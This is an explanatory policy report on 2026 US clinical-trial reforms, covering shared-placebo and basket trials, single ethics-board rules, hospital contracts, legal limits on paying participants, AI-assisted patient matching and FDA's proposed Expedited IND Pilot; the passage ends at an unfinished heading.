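Suppose three companies each have a drug for the same lung disease. In separate trials, each might give its drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100, for a total of 600 patients. An umbrella trial could compare all three drugs with one shared placebo group. FDA suggests making the shared group larger than each drug group, and the most efficient ratio for three drugs is about 1.7 to 1. With 79 patients on each drug and 137 on placebo, the trial would measure each drug's effect as precisely as the separate trials, with 374 patients instead of 600. A volunteer's chance of getting the placebo would fall from 50% to 37%.

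If a fourth drug joins a year later, FDA generally wants its main comparison to include only placebo patients who joined after that and could have received the new drug. Comparing it with earlier placebo patients could make it look better than it is, because care may have improved in the meantime or the later patients may be less ill.

Sharing a placebo group also links the drugs' results. If the placebo patients do unusually badly by chance, all three drugs look better than they are. The expected number of false successes is the same as in separate trials, but they are more likely to occur together. FDA generally does not ask for a stricter threshold to make up for testing several different drugs, because it would not ask for one if the drugs were tested in separate trials.

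#### What the revision adds

The main addition to the 2023 draft is a section on basket trials. If a disease is too rare to provide enough patients, researchers can sometimes borrow results from related diseases in the same trial. This makes the estimate of the drug's effect more precise if the drug works similarly in all of them, but if it works in only one, borrowing can make it look useful in the others. FDA wants sponsors to justify the method in advance and report the effect in each disease separately.

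FDA also connects the two drafts in this section, saying that one substudy could serve as the single pivotal trial and a related substudy could provide the confirmatory evidence. A company could then get all its evidence of effectiveness from one basket trial. This would be efficient, but the substudies would share doctors, procedures and perhaps mistakes, so their results would confirm each other less well than those of separate trials. FDA expects more persuasive results from a substudy that is the only well-controlled trial in its disease.

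In the roadmap, HHS suggests that master protocols could make enrolling patients easier. But they may not make trials start sooner. FDA warns that their complexity can lengthen start-up and that the sponsor may need several meetings before filing the IND. FDA's advice may not apply to drugs that nobody has taken before, so the lung tablet would probably have to finish its first trial on its own.

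Comments on the master protocols draft closed on 24 August. Two industry groups wanted FDA to align the draft more closely with other countries' rules, and a group representing trial sites questioned whether it was practical for sites, according to RAPS's *Industry, patient groups seek changes to FDA’s revised master protocols guidance*. Comments on the one-trial draft closed on 22 September. FDA still listed both as revised drafts in late November.

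## June 2026: Ethics review, contracts and NIH's trial networks

Once its IND takes effect, the lung company still needs an ethics board's approval and a contract with every participating hospital, so the first volunteer may not get a tablet for months. HHS wants a rule that would give each multi-site trial a single ethics board. HHS has no comparable plan for contracts, which probably cause more of the delay.

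### 90 days or 160

NIH's National Cancer Institute (NCI) recommends that a site activate a trial within 90 days. HHS judges American hospitals against that target and says "some data" show activation times well above 160 days.

Both figures are rough. HHS does not say when either period begins, or how many hospitals take more than 160 days. Its sources include a 2017 conference abstract for the target and a 2023 commentary from the Association of American Cancer Institutes for the actual times. Chew and Hauke write that activation "routinely exceeds" 160 days, a stronger claim than HHS makes.

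Still, 160 days is plausible, because it is close to the Tufts survey's average of 180 days for sites that a company already knows. The 90-day target is not very ambitious, because an American hospital that took the full 90 days would still be slower than the six to 12 weeks that HHS gives for Australian sites, if the two figures measure the same thing.

HHS blames budget and contract talks for much of the delay. Sponsors often change the protocol during the talks. If the lung company adds a scan to each visit, for example, the hospital has to work out the cost again. The two sides also have different priorities and communicate badly.

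### Ten boards and one protocol

For a trial at a single clinic, ethics review causes delay mainly when the board waits for the IND, a practice FDA hopes to change in its pilot. In multi-site trials, it can also cause delay when each hospital sends the same protocol to its own board.

FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022), the proposed rule on single review, explains how one board can delay the others. Suppose the lung company runs a later trial at ten hospitals. Nine boards approve the protocol, but the tenth wants an extra blood test. If the company changes the protocol at all ten hospitals, the other nine boards may have to review it again.

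A single IRB would prevent this, but it would not necessarily get the first patient into the trial sooner, because a trial can begin at whichever hospital is ready first. If the fastest of the ten boards takes three weeks and the slowest takes ten, a single board that takes five weeks would save the slowest hospital five weeks but delay the fastest by two. And if every hospital takes 12 weeks to negotiate its contract, and does so during the ethics review, no hospital would open any sooner.

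HHS seems to recognise this, since it lists the reform in the roadmap under later-stage development.

### What the rules require

The Common Rule is a shared set of federal rules on research with people. HHS and 15 other departments and agencies adopted it in 1991, and it covers research that they conduct or fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). In 2017, HHS and the other departments revised the rule to require a single IRB for most multi-site studies in the United States by 20 January 2020 (HHS, 2017). NIH introduced its own single-IRB requirement in January 2018.

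FDA has separate rules for trials of drugs and devices, whoever pays for them. These rules have let hospitals share an IRB since 1981, and FDA published guidance encouraging this in 2006, but they don't require it. Companies pay for most of the multi-site trials that FDA regulates, so the federal funding rules don't apply to those trials. In 2022, FDA proposed requiring all American hospitals in a multi-site trial to use the same IRB.

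| Type of trial, at several US sites | Single IRB required now? | Under FDA's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Funded by NIH | Yes, since 2018 | Yes |
| Funded by another department that follows the Common Rule | Yes, since 2020 | Yes |
| Funded by a company, under an IND | No | Yes |
| Funded by a company, on a marketed drug that needs no IND | No | No |
| Funded by a company, on a low-risk device | No | No |

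A trial could also use several boards if a law, including a Native American tribe's law, requires it, or if the trial tests a highly specialised product that only a few experts in different places understand. FDA expects the second exception to be rare.

FDA also asked whether to exempt trials with only a few sites. An HHS advisory committee had suggested considering an exemption for trials with five or fewer. If FDA agreed, the rule would not cover many first-in-human trials, because a study of 20 to 80 people rarely needs more than a few sites.

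#### Four years without a final rule

The public had until 28 November 2022 to comment on the proposal. FDA later scheduled the final rule for January 2026, according to WCG's *Demystifying FDA Processes*, but did not issue it that month. In the roadmap, HHS did not commit FDA to finishing the rule, but a footnote cites the proposal's entry in the federal list of planned rules. This supports Ropes & Gray's view that the proposal is still active. FDA does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

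BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) warns that the process can take more than a year. FDA could be quicker if it keeps the 2022 text, but it proposed giving hospitals and sponsors a year to prepare. Even if FDA published the final rule in January 2027, the rule would apply only to trials that an IRB first approved in January 2028 or later.

HHS may also change the Common Rule in the meantime. APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), a list from an association of public universities, includes a planned HHS proposal on exemptions and IRB oversight. FDA's rule is supposed to match the Common Rule, so a change there could give FDA a reason to wait.

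### Does a single board save time?

FDA cites only one measurement of time saved in its case for the rule. It comes from a study of NCI's central IRB, which reviews cancer trials for many hospitals. The study measured how long sites took to reopen a trial that had closed temporarily because of a major protocol change. Sites that used the central board took less than 48 hours on average, while those that used their own boards took 40.5 days to put the same changes into effect.

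The central board probably explains much of this gap, because it can approve a change once for all its hospitals. But the comparison was not randomised, and the hospitals that had joined the central board may already have been better organised. The study measured how fast existing trials resumed. A new trial needs a full first review, a contract and trained staff, so a single IRB alone is unlikely to make it start 40 days sooner.

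A comparison of start-up times before and after NIH's requirement took effect would be better evidence. FDA does not make one, although the requirement had been in force for more than four years when FDA published its proposal. FDA cites work by Greene and Geiger, who found that multiple reviews add time, use up grant money and lead to different consent forms at different sites, but FDA does not say how much time they add.

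FDA's estimate of savings is also uncertain. It expects benefits of $117 million to $1,016 million a year, with a central estimate of $453 million, and costs of $30 million to $134 million. FDA gets its range of net savings, $87 million to $882 million, by subtracting the lowest cost from the lowest benefit and the highest cost from the highest benefit. This is reasonable if costs and benefits both depend on how many trials the rule covers. But if the lowest benefit came with the highest cost, costs would exceed benefits by about $17 million a year.

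### Local knowledge and reliance agreements

When NIH proposed its policy in 2014, some universities argued that local review was too important to give up. A distant board may know little about a hospital's patients or state law. FDA replies that the hospital can send the board this information without reviewing the whole trial again.

That should work for most trials, but a single board can also lack some of the medical expertise a trial needs. The HHS advisory committee gave the example of a study that treats pregnant women at one site and follows their babies at another. A board with expertise in obstetrics might know little about newborns. FDA asked for comments on whether such studies need an exception.

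A study by the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a public-private partnership, found that hospitals also worried about the quality of an outside board's work and whether it would follow the rules. The study concluded that hospitals were partly confusing their own duties with the board's. A hospital that relies on an outside board still has to make sure its doctors are qualified and its pharmacy can handle the drug. The Common Rule also lets the hospital keep its internal ethics review, although that review no longer has any legal status. Some duplication could therefore survive the reform.

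The hospital and the outside board also need to record who is responsible for what, usually in a reliance agreement. FDA admits that setting up these agreements will be a burden at first. It also lists as costs training, liability insurance and the income that hospital boards would lose.

FDA's proposal does not specify who would choose the board. In federally funded research, the funding agency chooses it or must approve the lead institution's choice. In a company's trial, the sponsor would probably choose. WCG, which sells IRB reviews and could gain business from the rule, says hospitals would have to accept the sponsor's board or stay out of the trial. A sponsor could then pick a board because it is quick or lenient, and no second board would be there to catch a mistake. FDA says it knows of no difficulties in selecting boards that would justify a rule on who chooses. It also expects inspections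 to be more efficient, because one inspection could cover the ethics review for many sites.

### What NIH can do

NIH can attach conditions to its grants without waiting for FDA's rule, but those conditions would apply only to research NIH funds. NIH also supports networks of hospitals, including NCI's designated cancer centres and the institutions that hold NIH's Clinical and Translational Science Awards. HHS wants to use these networks to test better ways of running trials.

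One plan is to expand SMART IRB, a national reliance agreement for multi-site studies. A hospital that joins can rely on other members' review boards without negotiating a new agreement for each study. The expansion could make FDA's rule easier to adopt if more hospitals that run company trials join.

NIH also plans to write reusable playbooks that record the scientific, manufacturing, regulatory and practical steps of a programme. These would help most with treatments that share a method, such as gene therapies for different rare diseases. The lung company could reuse a checklist for opening a site, but it would still have to do its own toxicology and manufacturing work.

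NCI is working with cancer centres to speed up activation and improve enrolment, according to Ropes & Gray. In the roadmap, HHS gives no new target for activation and no date for reaching the old one.

NIH will also ask the public how to measure whether a trial is on track. It wants measures that help it start trials faster, step in early when one is in trouble, and decide whether to continue it. In July, Ropes & Gray could find no date for this request. The definitions will matter as much as the targets, because a hospital can appear faster by measuring from a later starting point.

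NIH wants more decentralised trials for patients in rural and tribal communities. In these trials, people do some or all of their visits at home or at a local clinic. NIH plans to use telehealth, remote monitoring and AI tools for recruitment, consent and follow-up. Such trials suit later-stage testing of drugs whose main risks doctors already understand. The lung tablet's first volunteers would need close observation, so they would probably have to stay in or near a specialised clinic.

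#### Trials too small to give an answer

NIH also wants to stop funding underpowered trials, which are too small to detect a real effect reliably. Suppose 40% of patients with the lung disease improve on a placebo and 60% on the tablet. By the standard formula, a trial with 20 patients in each group has just under a one in four chance of a statistically significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 97 patients in each group.

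The small trial would therefore usually miss a drug that works. When it did succeed, it would overestimate the benefit, because with so few patients the difference between the groups usually has to be around 30 percentage points to be statistically significant, and the true difference is only 20.

Small trials could still be worth funding if NIH then tested each success in a larger trial. NIH could enroll about 200 patients in one large trial of one drug, or split them among five small trials of different drugs. If one drug in five works, the five small trials would find 0.24 effective drugs on average, compared with 0.16 for the large trial. But about 29% of the small trials' successes would be false positives, compared with 11% for the large trial.

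HHS says critics have faulted the system for small, underpowered studies, but it does not say how many NIH trials have this problem or set a minimum statistical power. NIH plans a more structured application form, which should help reviewers judge a trial's potential significance. It is also updating its 1998 policy on data and safety monitoring.

Reviewers will need to be selective in requiring statistical power. A first-in-human trial can be well designed even if it has almost no chance of proving that the drug works, and some rare diseases have too few patients for a large trial.

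### Contracts between companies and hospitals

A trial contract sets the hospital's payment for each patient and visit. It also covers who pays if the drug injures someone, who owns the data and when the doctors can publish their results. FDA does not approve these terms, and HHS proposes no rule about them. The department says it will "use its influence" as both a regulator and a funder of research, and it plans to hold roundtables on hospital contracting, which had no dates as of July.

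HHS recommends master trial agreements, in which a company and a hospital settle the legal terms once and use them for every later trial. Each new trial needs only a budget and a few details. This saves time for a large company that keeps returning to the same hospitals. The lung company has one drug and no earlier contracts, so it would benefit only if it hired a CRO that already had such agreements.

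Australia has a standard national contract for clinical trials, which Chew and Hauke say removes much of the negotiation at each site. A standard contract would help a small company more than a master agreement would, because even a first-time sponsor can use it. HHS does not propose an American version. NIH could encourage the hospitals in its networks to accept one, but companies would also have to agree to it, and they would still have to negotiate the price with the hospitals.

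In theory, HHS could go further and try to make standard contract terms a condition of taking part in Medicare, which it runs and which pays most American hospitals. That would be a drastic way to speed up a private negotiation, and the department has not suggested it.

Chew and Hauke conclude that TrialBlazer concentrates on the IND and leaves the delays at trial sites "largely unaddressed". That criticism is a little harsh on the ethics reforms but fair about contracts. In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive (2026), an industry executive named Graham complained more broadly that the government's efforts were "a series of one-off initiatives". Graham said that nine or ten major stakeholders needed to work together but were not doing so.

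Chew and Hauke want FDA to judge its pilot by the time until the first patient receives a dose, as well as by how quickly INDs clear. If the lung company files its IND six months sooner but then spends those six months waiting for a contract, its volunteers gain nothing, and only the time to first dose would show this.

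## June 2026: Enrolling patients through payments, referrals and health records

After a hospital has its contract and ethics approval, it still has to find patients. For example, HHS says that fewer than 5% of cancer patients receive treatment in a trial, although more than 70% are willing to take part. HHS hopes to narrow this gap by making it legally safer to pay participants and by using electronic health records to show doctors which trials are open.

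### Why willing patients don't join

HHS takes both figures from a 2024 article in JAMA Network Open, without saying who counted as willing. The 70% matches a survey from 2000, in which Robert Comis and colleagues asked American adults, most of whom did not have cancer, about joining a cancer trial. About 32% said they would be very willing, and another 38% were inclined to join but had reservations.

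Patients' responses to actual trial offers are better evidence. Joseph Unger of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center and colleagues pooled 35 studies in 2021 and found that 55% of cancer patients who were offered a trial agreed to join.

Most patients are never offered a place in a clinical trial. In a 2019 review, Unger's group found that about 56 of every 100 cancer patients attended a hospital with no suitable trial, and another 22 did not meet the entry criteria. About 15 could have joined but did not, and 8 joined.

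If payments persuaded all 15, participation would nearly triple, but only to 23%. The 56 need someone to tell them about a trial at another hospital and a way to get there, so travel money and better searches for trials would achieve more together than either would alone.

### What a trial costs the patient

The sponsor usually provides the experimental drug for free. The hospital normally bills Medicare or another insurer for routine care during the trial, such as a scan the patient would have needed anyway, and the patient owes part of that bill.

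Travel is often the bigger problem. ACS CAN (2026), the advocacy arm of the American Cancer Society, cites a 2024 study in which almost three-quarters of cancer trial participants reported financial burdens from travelling for treatment. About 63% needed more than $500 a month to cover the costs of the trial, and 18% needed more than $2,000. A survey that ACS CAN ran with HHS found financial stress in almost two-thirds of participants, but it covered only 112 people.

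Nearly 38% of Americans over 35 would have to drive more than 50 miles to reach a trial site funded by the National Cancer Institute. Trials also are not concentrated where cancer is most common. West Virginia has the second-highest cancer rate of any state, but ACS CAN counted 85 cancer trials within 100 miles of its capital, compared with 1,811 within 100 miles of Connecticut's.

Stipends paid to trial patients are taxable and can push someone on Medicaid over the programme's income limit. Federal law already exempts up to $2,000 a year from rare-disease trials when a state decides who qualifies for Medicaid. HHS mentions both problems but proposes no specific solution to either.

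HHS also writes that some studies find payment "rare or inadequate". But its own 2025 analysis of 7,648 American studies found that roughly 60% offered participants some compensation, according to Ropes & Gray. So payment is common, though the amounts may still be too small.

### Two laws on paying patients

The federal anti-kickback law makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully pay for business that will be billed to a federal health programme. The maximum penalty is a $100,000 fine and ten years in prison. The law applies, for example, to a laboratory that pays doctors for every blood test they order, but it can also cover payments to patients.

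A second law imposes civil penalties for giving Medicare or Medicaid patients anything likely to influence which hospital, doctor or supplier they choose. The government must prove that the giver knew or should have known the gift was likely to have that effect, but not that the giver meant to break the law.

Suppose the lung company runs a later trial and pays for a Medicare patient's hotel. The hospital gives her the tablet free but bills Medicare for a chest scan. The company wanted a participant and had no interest in selling a scan, but its payment still led to a Medicare bill. The payment may also have drawn her away from a hospital closer to home.

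A prosecution over a hotel bill seems unlikely, because the government would have to prove criminal intent. Companies are cautious anyway, since the government can also bar an offender from federal health programmes. For a drug company, that could mean losing Medicare as a customer.

The problem hardly arises when a company tests a drug in healthy volunteers and pays for everything itself, because nobody bills Medicare. Ropes & Gray cites a study in which these volunteers earned a median of $3,070 per Phase 1 trial. Changing the payment rules would therefore help later trials and early trials in patients more than the typical first-in-human trial that TrialBlazer is trying to keep in the United States.

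#### Permission for one company at a time

A company can ask HHS's inspector general for an advisory opinion on its plans. Over two decades, the office has published ten favourable opinions involving trial participants, all about waiving or paying the patient's share of a medical bill. It has never issued one on travel, childcare or stipends, according to *Medicare and State Health Care Programs*, the request for information it published as part of TrialBlazer.

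In a 2023 opinion, the office let a device maker pay up to $2,000 of each Medicare patient's share of the cost, as Morgan Lewis' *Manufacturers Should Carefully Evaluate OIG’s Approval of Medicare Cost Sharing Subsidies* (2024) reports. In March 2026, three months before TrialBlazer, the office approved a similar plan for an implant that treats heart failure (HHS OIG's *OIG Advisory Opinion No. 26-05* (2026)). Under that plan, the company would pay each patient's full share, according to the law firm Garfunkel Wild.

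In the March case, the office found that the payments would technically be illegal under both laws, but that the risk of abuse was too low to justify punishing them, as Katten's *OIG Greenlights Cost Sharing Subsidies for Medicare Enrollees* explains. The payments were a reasonable way to recruit and keep patients and were unlikely to cause unnecessary treatment or improper costs for Medicare, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *OIG Issues Favorable Advisory Opinion on Clinical Trial Cost Sharing Subsidies*.

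The office worries about "seeding", in which a manufacturer pays for a patient's early treatment to secure later sales. Foley & Lardner's *OIG Opines on Subsidizing Medicare Cost-Sharing for Clinical Trials* notes that the 2023 device avoided this problem because patients would normally need it only once. The lung tablet is a harder case because a patient with a chronic disease might take it for years after approval, with Medicare paying.

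### A patient who lives 120 miles away

Suppose a Medicare patient with no supplementary insurance joins the lung trial. She lives 120 miles from the hospital and must visit eight times. Medicare allows $2,500 for her routine tests, and she owes 20%, or $500. Driving 1,920 miles at 70 cents a mile costs $1,344, and eight hotel nights at $150 cost $1,200. Without help, she would spend $3,044 to take part.

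The table applies the two laws, the existing opinions and the concerns in the RFI to what the company might offer her.

| Payment | Legal position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Free tablets and tests done only for research | Allowed in practice | Nobody bills Medicare for them |
| Her $500 share, if the company has its own favourable opinion | Allowed | The opinion protects this company in this trial |
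| Her $500 share, without an opinion | Uncertain | Earlier opinions suggest a low risk, but they protect only the companies that asked |
| $2,544 for driving and hotels | Uncertain | The office has never given its view on travel costs in trials |
| $100 a visit for her time | More uncertain | The payment does not repay a documented expense |
| $1,000 for finishing the trial | Risky | It looks most like an inducement, and an ethics board may object too |
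| Cash for moving the rest of her care to the trial hospital | Very risky | It steers her towards other services that Medicare pays for |

Her largest cost is among those with the least legal protection. An existing safe harbour for local transport would not help her, because it stops at 75 miles for rural patients, does not cover hotels, and excludes companies that mainly supply health products.

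### Fourteen questions about a safe harbour

The RFI contains 14 questions, and the comment period closed on 24 August. The inspector general asked which payments help, whether to cap them or limit them to patients in financial need, and who should be allowed to pay. The office also asked whether to protect only government-sponsored trials, and whether ethics board review is a real safeguard against fraud.

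Patient groups had wanted this for years. In February, ACS CAN (2026) and 24 other organisations had proposed a safe harbour in response to the office's annual call for ideas. In August, 128 other groups joined ACS CAN's comment. One of them, the National Health Council (2026), represents nearly 200 organisations and also sent its own comment.

ACS CAN wants a safe harbour for payments that cover patients' travel, lodging, meals, childcare and medical bills, and for modest stipends. An ethics board would approve the payments in advance, and the sponsor would record each one. The sponsor could not pass the cost on to Medicare or require patients to use anything outside the trial. One safe harbour under the anti-kickback law would be enough, because it would automatically protect the payments under the civil law too, whereas an exception under the civil law would not protect them under the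 anti-kickback law.

ACS CAN opposes limiting protection to government trials because companies sponsor nearly ten times as many cancer trials as NIH. It also argues that payments would not raise Medicare's costs, since cancer patients need care whether or not they join a trial. This argument is mostly convincing for cancer, but less so for a mild chronic disease, where a trial could lead to visits and tests that the patient would otherwise have skipped.

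ACS CAN did not answer the questions about whether trials now cap payments and who may make them. These are two of the most important questions for preventing fraud, because a payment from the patient's own doctor is more worrying than one from a distant sponsor.

The MRCT Center (2026), a research policy group at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard, supports a similar safe harbour but would also allow small incentives. Both groups want a formal rule, and informal guidance until then.

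The inspector general does not appear to have proposed a rule or issued guidance by early December 2026. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, wrote in September that the government was "poised to allow" payments but had not decided which kinds. That may be optimistic, since a request for information does not commit the office to any action.

### Undue influence or unfair burden

Some ethicists and ethics boards worry that money could persuade people to take risks they would otherwise refuse. The MRCT Center replies that a board must judge a trial's risks without counting payment as a benefit, so it cannot use payment to justify approving an otherwise unacceptable trial.

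This answer works well for trials that are too dangerous for anyone, but less well for a reasonable trial that is dangerous for one particular person. Someone who badly needs $3,000 might hide a heart condition to qualify, and the board would not know.

In 2021, Scott Halpern and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested whether payment increases enrollment by randomly offering people different amounts to join two real trials. In a trial on quitting smoking, 22% agreed to join without payment, 36% for $200 and 47% for $500. In a trial on getting hospital patients to walk more, offers of up to $300 made no clear difference. The researchers found no sign that money made people ignore the risks or that it mainly influenced poorer people.

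Both trials were fairly safe, and the largest payment was about a sixth of what a healthy volunteer typically earns in a Phase 1 trial. The results ease concerns about repaying the lung patient's travel costs, but they provide little evidence about large payments for risky trials.

The opposite worry is that unpaid trials exclude people who cannot afford to join. ACS CAN cites a study in which cancer patients with household incomes under $50,000 were 32% less likely to take part. It also says ethics boards limit payments too strictly because federal guidance is vague. FDA has said, however, that reasonable reimbursement for travel and lodging does not raise concerns about undue influence.

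The MRCT Center suggests that sponsors base stipends on a multiple of the minimum wage, so that a banker and a cleaner get the same amount for the same time. At twice the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, the lung patient would receive $580 for eight five-hour visits.

MRCT Center also wants sponsors to pay participants throughout the trial, because those who quit would lose any money held back until the end. In a survey of nearly 1,000 cancer survivors that ACS CAN cites, most preferred to receive the money in advance. That would help people who can't afford to pay for a hotel and wait two months for a refund.

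### Doctors who could refer patients

HHS attributes part of the enrolment gap to the obstacles doctors face in referring patients. To refer a patient, a doctor has to find a trial, read its long list of entry criteria, explain the trial and coordinate with the trial hospital. HHS says doctors are not properly paid for this, and that many in community clinics know little about which trials exist.

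Paying doctors a fee for each referral would bring sponsors close to what the anti-kickback law is meant to prevent, and the RFI covers payments only to participants. Medicare could instead pay doctors for the time they spend discussing trials, whether or not the patient joins. HHS has not proposed this. In the roadmap, it says only that FDA will "explore" incentives with others.

The FDA also plans more guidance on running randomised trials as part of ordinary care. Patients could then join a trial through their own clinic instead of being referred elsewhere. Like decentralised trials, such trials are better suited to later-stage testing.

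### Linking health records to the trials register

About 99% of hospitals and 90% of other providers use certified electronic records, according to HHS. ONC, which sets the certification standards, "could propose" that these records connect to the ClinicalTrials.gov register. HHS does not describe the design in detail, but it might work like this:

1. A doctor opens the record of a patient with lung disease.
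2. The software sends the diagnosis and the patient's location to the register.
3. The register returns a list of nearby trials that are recruiting.
4. The doctor or a nurse compares the patient with each trial's entry criteria.
5. If one looks suitable, the doctor discusses it with her and contacts the trial site.

The link would automate the second and third steps, which a doctor can already do in a few minutes on the register's website. The fourth step takes much longer. The link would still help doctors who never think to look, but certification only makes developers build the function and cannot make busy doctors use it.

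#### Entry criteria that a computer can read

ONC's other idea deals with the fourth step. Sponsors write protocols as ordinary text, so a computer cannot reliably check a patient against them. HHS wants "computable" protocols, in which each criterion is also written as a precise instruction for a computer.

If the lung trial excludes anyone who has taken oral steroids in the past four weeks, a computer needs a list of codes for every oral steroid and a date to count back from. It also needs a rule for records that show no steroids, because the patient may have got them from a doctor who uses a different system. Some criteria are even harder for a computer to apply, such as one that excludes anyone the investigator considers unlikely to attend the visits.

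Three standards bodies are working on parts of the problem. The International Council for Harmonisation has a common template for protocols, CDISC has a model for the data in them, and HL7 is developing a format for exchanging them with health record systems. If sponsors adopted all three standards, they could reuse a protocol's logic in different systems, and regulators could check parts of it automatically. HHS suggests "substantial investments" to speed up this work but gives no amount.

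### AI that matches patients to trials

AI language models can process the protocol and the doctor's notes as ordinary text, so hospitals don't have to wait for the standards. NIH researchers led by Qiao Jin published one such system, TrialGPT, in 2024. It assessed individual criteria correctly about 87% of the time, and in a small test it cut the time people spent screening by about 43%.

If a trial has 20 criteria and errors are independent, a system with 87% accuracy per criterion would get all 20 right for only 6% of patients. In practice, many errors would not change the final answer, and models have improved greatly since GPT-4, the model TrialGPT used.

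A randomised trial at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, gives better evidence. Ozan Unlu and colleagues (2025) divided 4,476 possible candidates for a heart failure trial into two groups. Staff screened one group by hand and the other with help from an AI system. They found 458 eligible patients and enrolled 35 with the AI, compared with 284 and 19 without it.

The AI helped staff find more patients, but it did little to raise the share of eligible patients who enrolled, which was about 8% in the AI group and 7% in the other group. Refusals, distance, cost and the limited time staff had to contact people presumably stopped many of the rest. The study covered only one trial in one hospital group, where the records were probably better organised than in a small clinic.

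False alarms matter more when a hospital searches all its records. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 patients could join a trial. A system that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would list 585 people, of whom only 90 qualify. Checking 585 files is much easier than checking 10,000. But if the hospital wrote to everyone on the list, it would raise false hopes in most of them.

#### Whose job it is to protect the records

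A doctor or patient can look up trials for a diagnosis without revealing who the patient is, but searching records for suitable patients and contacting them generally involves information protected by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. A patient may accept a suggestion to join a trial from her own doctor but object if a drug company she has never dealt with knows her diagnosis.

Ropes & Gray notes that HHS has not said whether the software developer, the hospital or the sponsor would be responsible for following the privacy rules. It is also unclear when an outside company's search of a hospital's records would count under HIPAA as part of the hospital's normal operations. The HHS Office for Civil Rights could settle this with guidance, but HHS gave it no role in TrialBlazer.

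## June to August 2026: The proposed expedited pilot and the dispute over it

On 24 June 2026, FDA published a request for information on the Expedited IND Pilot, a proposal to let trials start sooner. Outside institutions would help sponsors prepare their INDs, and FDA would give feedback before the whole application is ready. FDA received more than 200 comments. Several trade groups liked the aim but worried that the outside institutions would add work. One research group asked FDA not to run the pilot as proposed.

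### What a Qualified Research Institution would do

FDA calls the outside bodies Qualified Research Institutions (QRIs). A QRI could be an academic medical centre, a hospital network, a contract research organisation, a regulatory consultancy or another research or review organisation. It would advise the sponsor on the nonclinical and manufacturing data and the clinical plan.

If the lung company joined, it would sign an agreement with a QRI, which would first check for conflicts of interest. The two would then meet regularly. The QRI's toxicologist might tell the company that a planned animal study is unnecessary for a four-week trial, or that it needs more data on impurities. The QRI would put this advice in writing and share it with FDA through a new online platform. The company could reject the advice, because it would still own the IND. The QRI would also help speed up ethics review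 and hospital contracts, and would give FDA data for evaluating the pilot.

To qualify, an institution would need experts in all three subjects, leaders who have worked on first-in-human INDs, and a good record with regulators. It would also need access to an ethics board and a Phase 1 site, either its own or a partner's. Few institutions are likely to have all of this in-house. For example, a university hospital with an ethics board and a Phase 1 site may have little experience of making a commercial drug, and a consultancy that knows INDs well may have no Phase 1 site.

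Under the pilot, FDA would still make every decision it makes now. Only FDA could clear a trial or order a hold, and it would keep its powers to inspect sites and disqualify investigators. Sponsors could skip the pilot and file in the ordinary way. Arnold & Porter still expects legal questions about FDA's basis for relying on QRIs. Those questions would become more pressing if FDA later certified QRIs formally, which it says the pilot might lead to.

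### Three things to test

FDA named three hypotheses:

1. Better-prepared INDs will lead to fewer clinical holds on Phase 1 trials.
2. Reviewing parts of the IND early will shorten FDA's own review.
3. Ethics review and site contracting can run alongside the preparation and review of the IND.

FDA's formal review lasts 30 days, so shortening it can't save more than that. Suppose FDA puts 9% of INDs on hold, and each hold delays a trial by a year. Ending holds altogether would then save about a month per IND on average, although the few companies that avoided one would gain far more. Speeding up ethics review and contracts could save more time, since site start-up takes about six months even on the shorter Tufts average.

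The list omits the largest time saving FDA hopes for. The agency believes that sponsors spend months on studies it never wanted, and a QRI could persuade them not to start those studies. FDA will see that saving only if it measures the time before filing as well as the holds and the review.

### What FDA explained in August

FDA held a public webinar on 6 August and extended the comment deadline from 22 July to 24 August (*Expedited IND Pilot Program Educational Webinar for Stakeholders*, FDA 2026). The most useful account of what officials said at the webinar is a lawyer's blog post, *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* (Wicks 2026).

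The 30-day clock will stay, and it will start only when FDA has the complete IND. In June, FDA had compared the proposed "rolling" process to its rolling review of applications to market a drug, in which a company submits finished sections one at a time. The day before the webinar, Mikhail still wrote that FDA planned to "review and accept" individual components as sponsors completed them. At the webinar, officials instead described a series of conversations before filing. A company and its QRI might bring a plan for the animal studies and get FDA's reaction before running them.

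This version would help the lung company more, because FDA's comments on the plan could keep it from starting an unnecessary toxicology study. Comments on a finished study come too late to save the months spent on it.

The saving depends on whether FDA stands by its advice. If a reviewer agrees in March that one animal species is enough, but FDA asks for a second in September, the company would have done better to test both from the start. Advice before an IND is normally non-binding, but officials said they intended to "stay true" to advice given in the pilot. Wicks points out that nobody yet knows what this means in practice. FDA can't promise it absolutely, because later results may show an unforeseen danger.

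Officials acknowledged that some of the largest time savings may come after the IND is filed. An ethics board could start work from a draft protocol, so that its approval and the hospital contracts are almost complete when FDA clears the trial. FDA might then ask for changes, and the board would have to review the protocol again. But if FDA clears most INDs without a hold, most of that early work will be usable.

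FDA expected to take applications from pairs of sponsors and QRIs in September and to choose participants in the fourth quarter. BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) reported that the first INDs would follow in 2027. FDA has since launched the pilot and set a deadline of 30 October for sponsors to ask to join.

### FDA's case for outside help

Mikhail argues that FDA designed its pre-IND process, with its single meeting, for simpler drugs and fewer of them. QRIs would give the repeated, detailed advice that FDA can't offer to everyone. Files would then be better prepared when they reach FDA, and disagreements would emerge while they are still easy to settle.

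FDA also argues that a drug's value first rises sharply when it has human data, which attract the investment needed for later trials. Getting those data six months sooner could determine whether a start-up with a year of money left can keep developing its drug.

All of this is plausible, but companies can already hire a CRO or a former regulator to help with an IND. The pilot mostly adds earlier and more frequent access to FDA. ACRO (2026), the trade association for CROs, thinks this access could matter as much as the QRIs or more, even though its members hope to become QRIs. It wants FDA to promise the kind of contact that developers of "breakthrough" drugs for serious diseases get, including frequent meetings and attention from senior managers. So far FDA has promised feedback "in real time" without saying how many meetings that means or how fast it will answer.

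### Is FDA's review the bottleneck?

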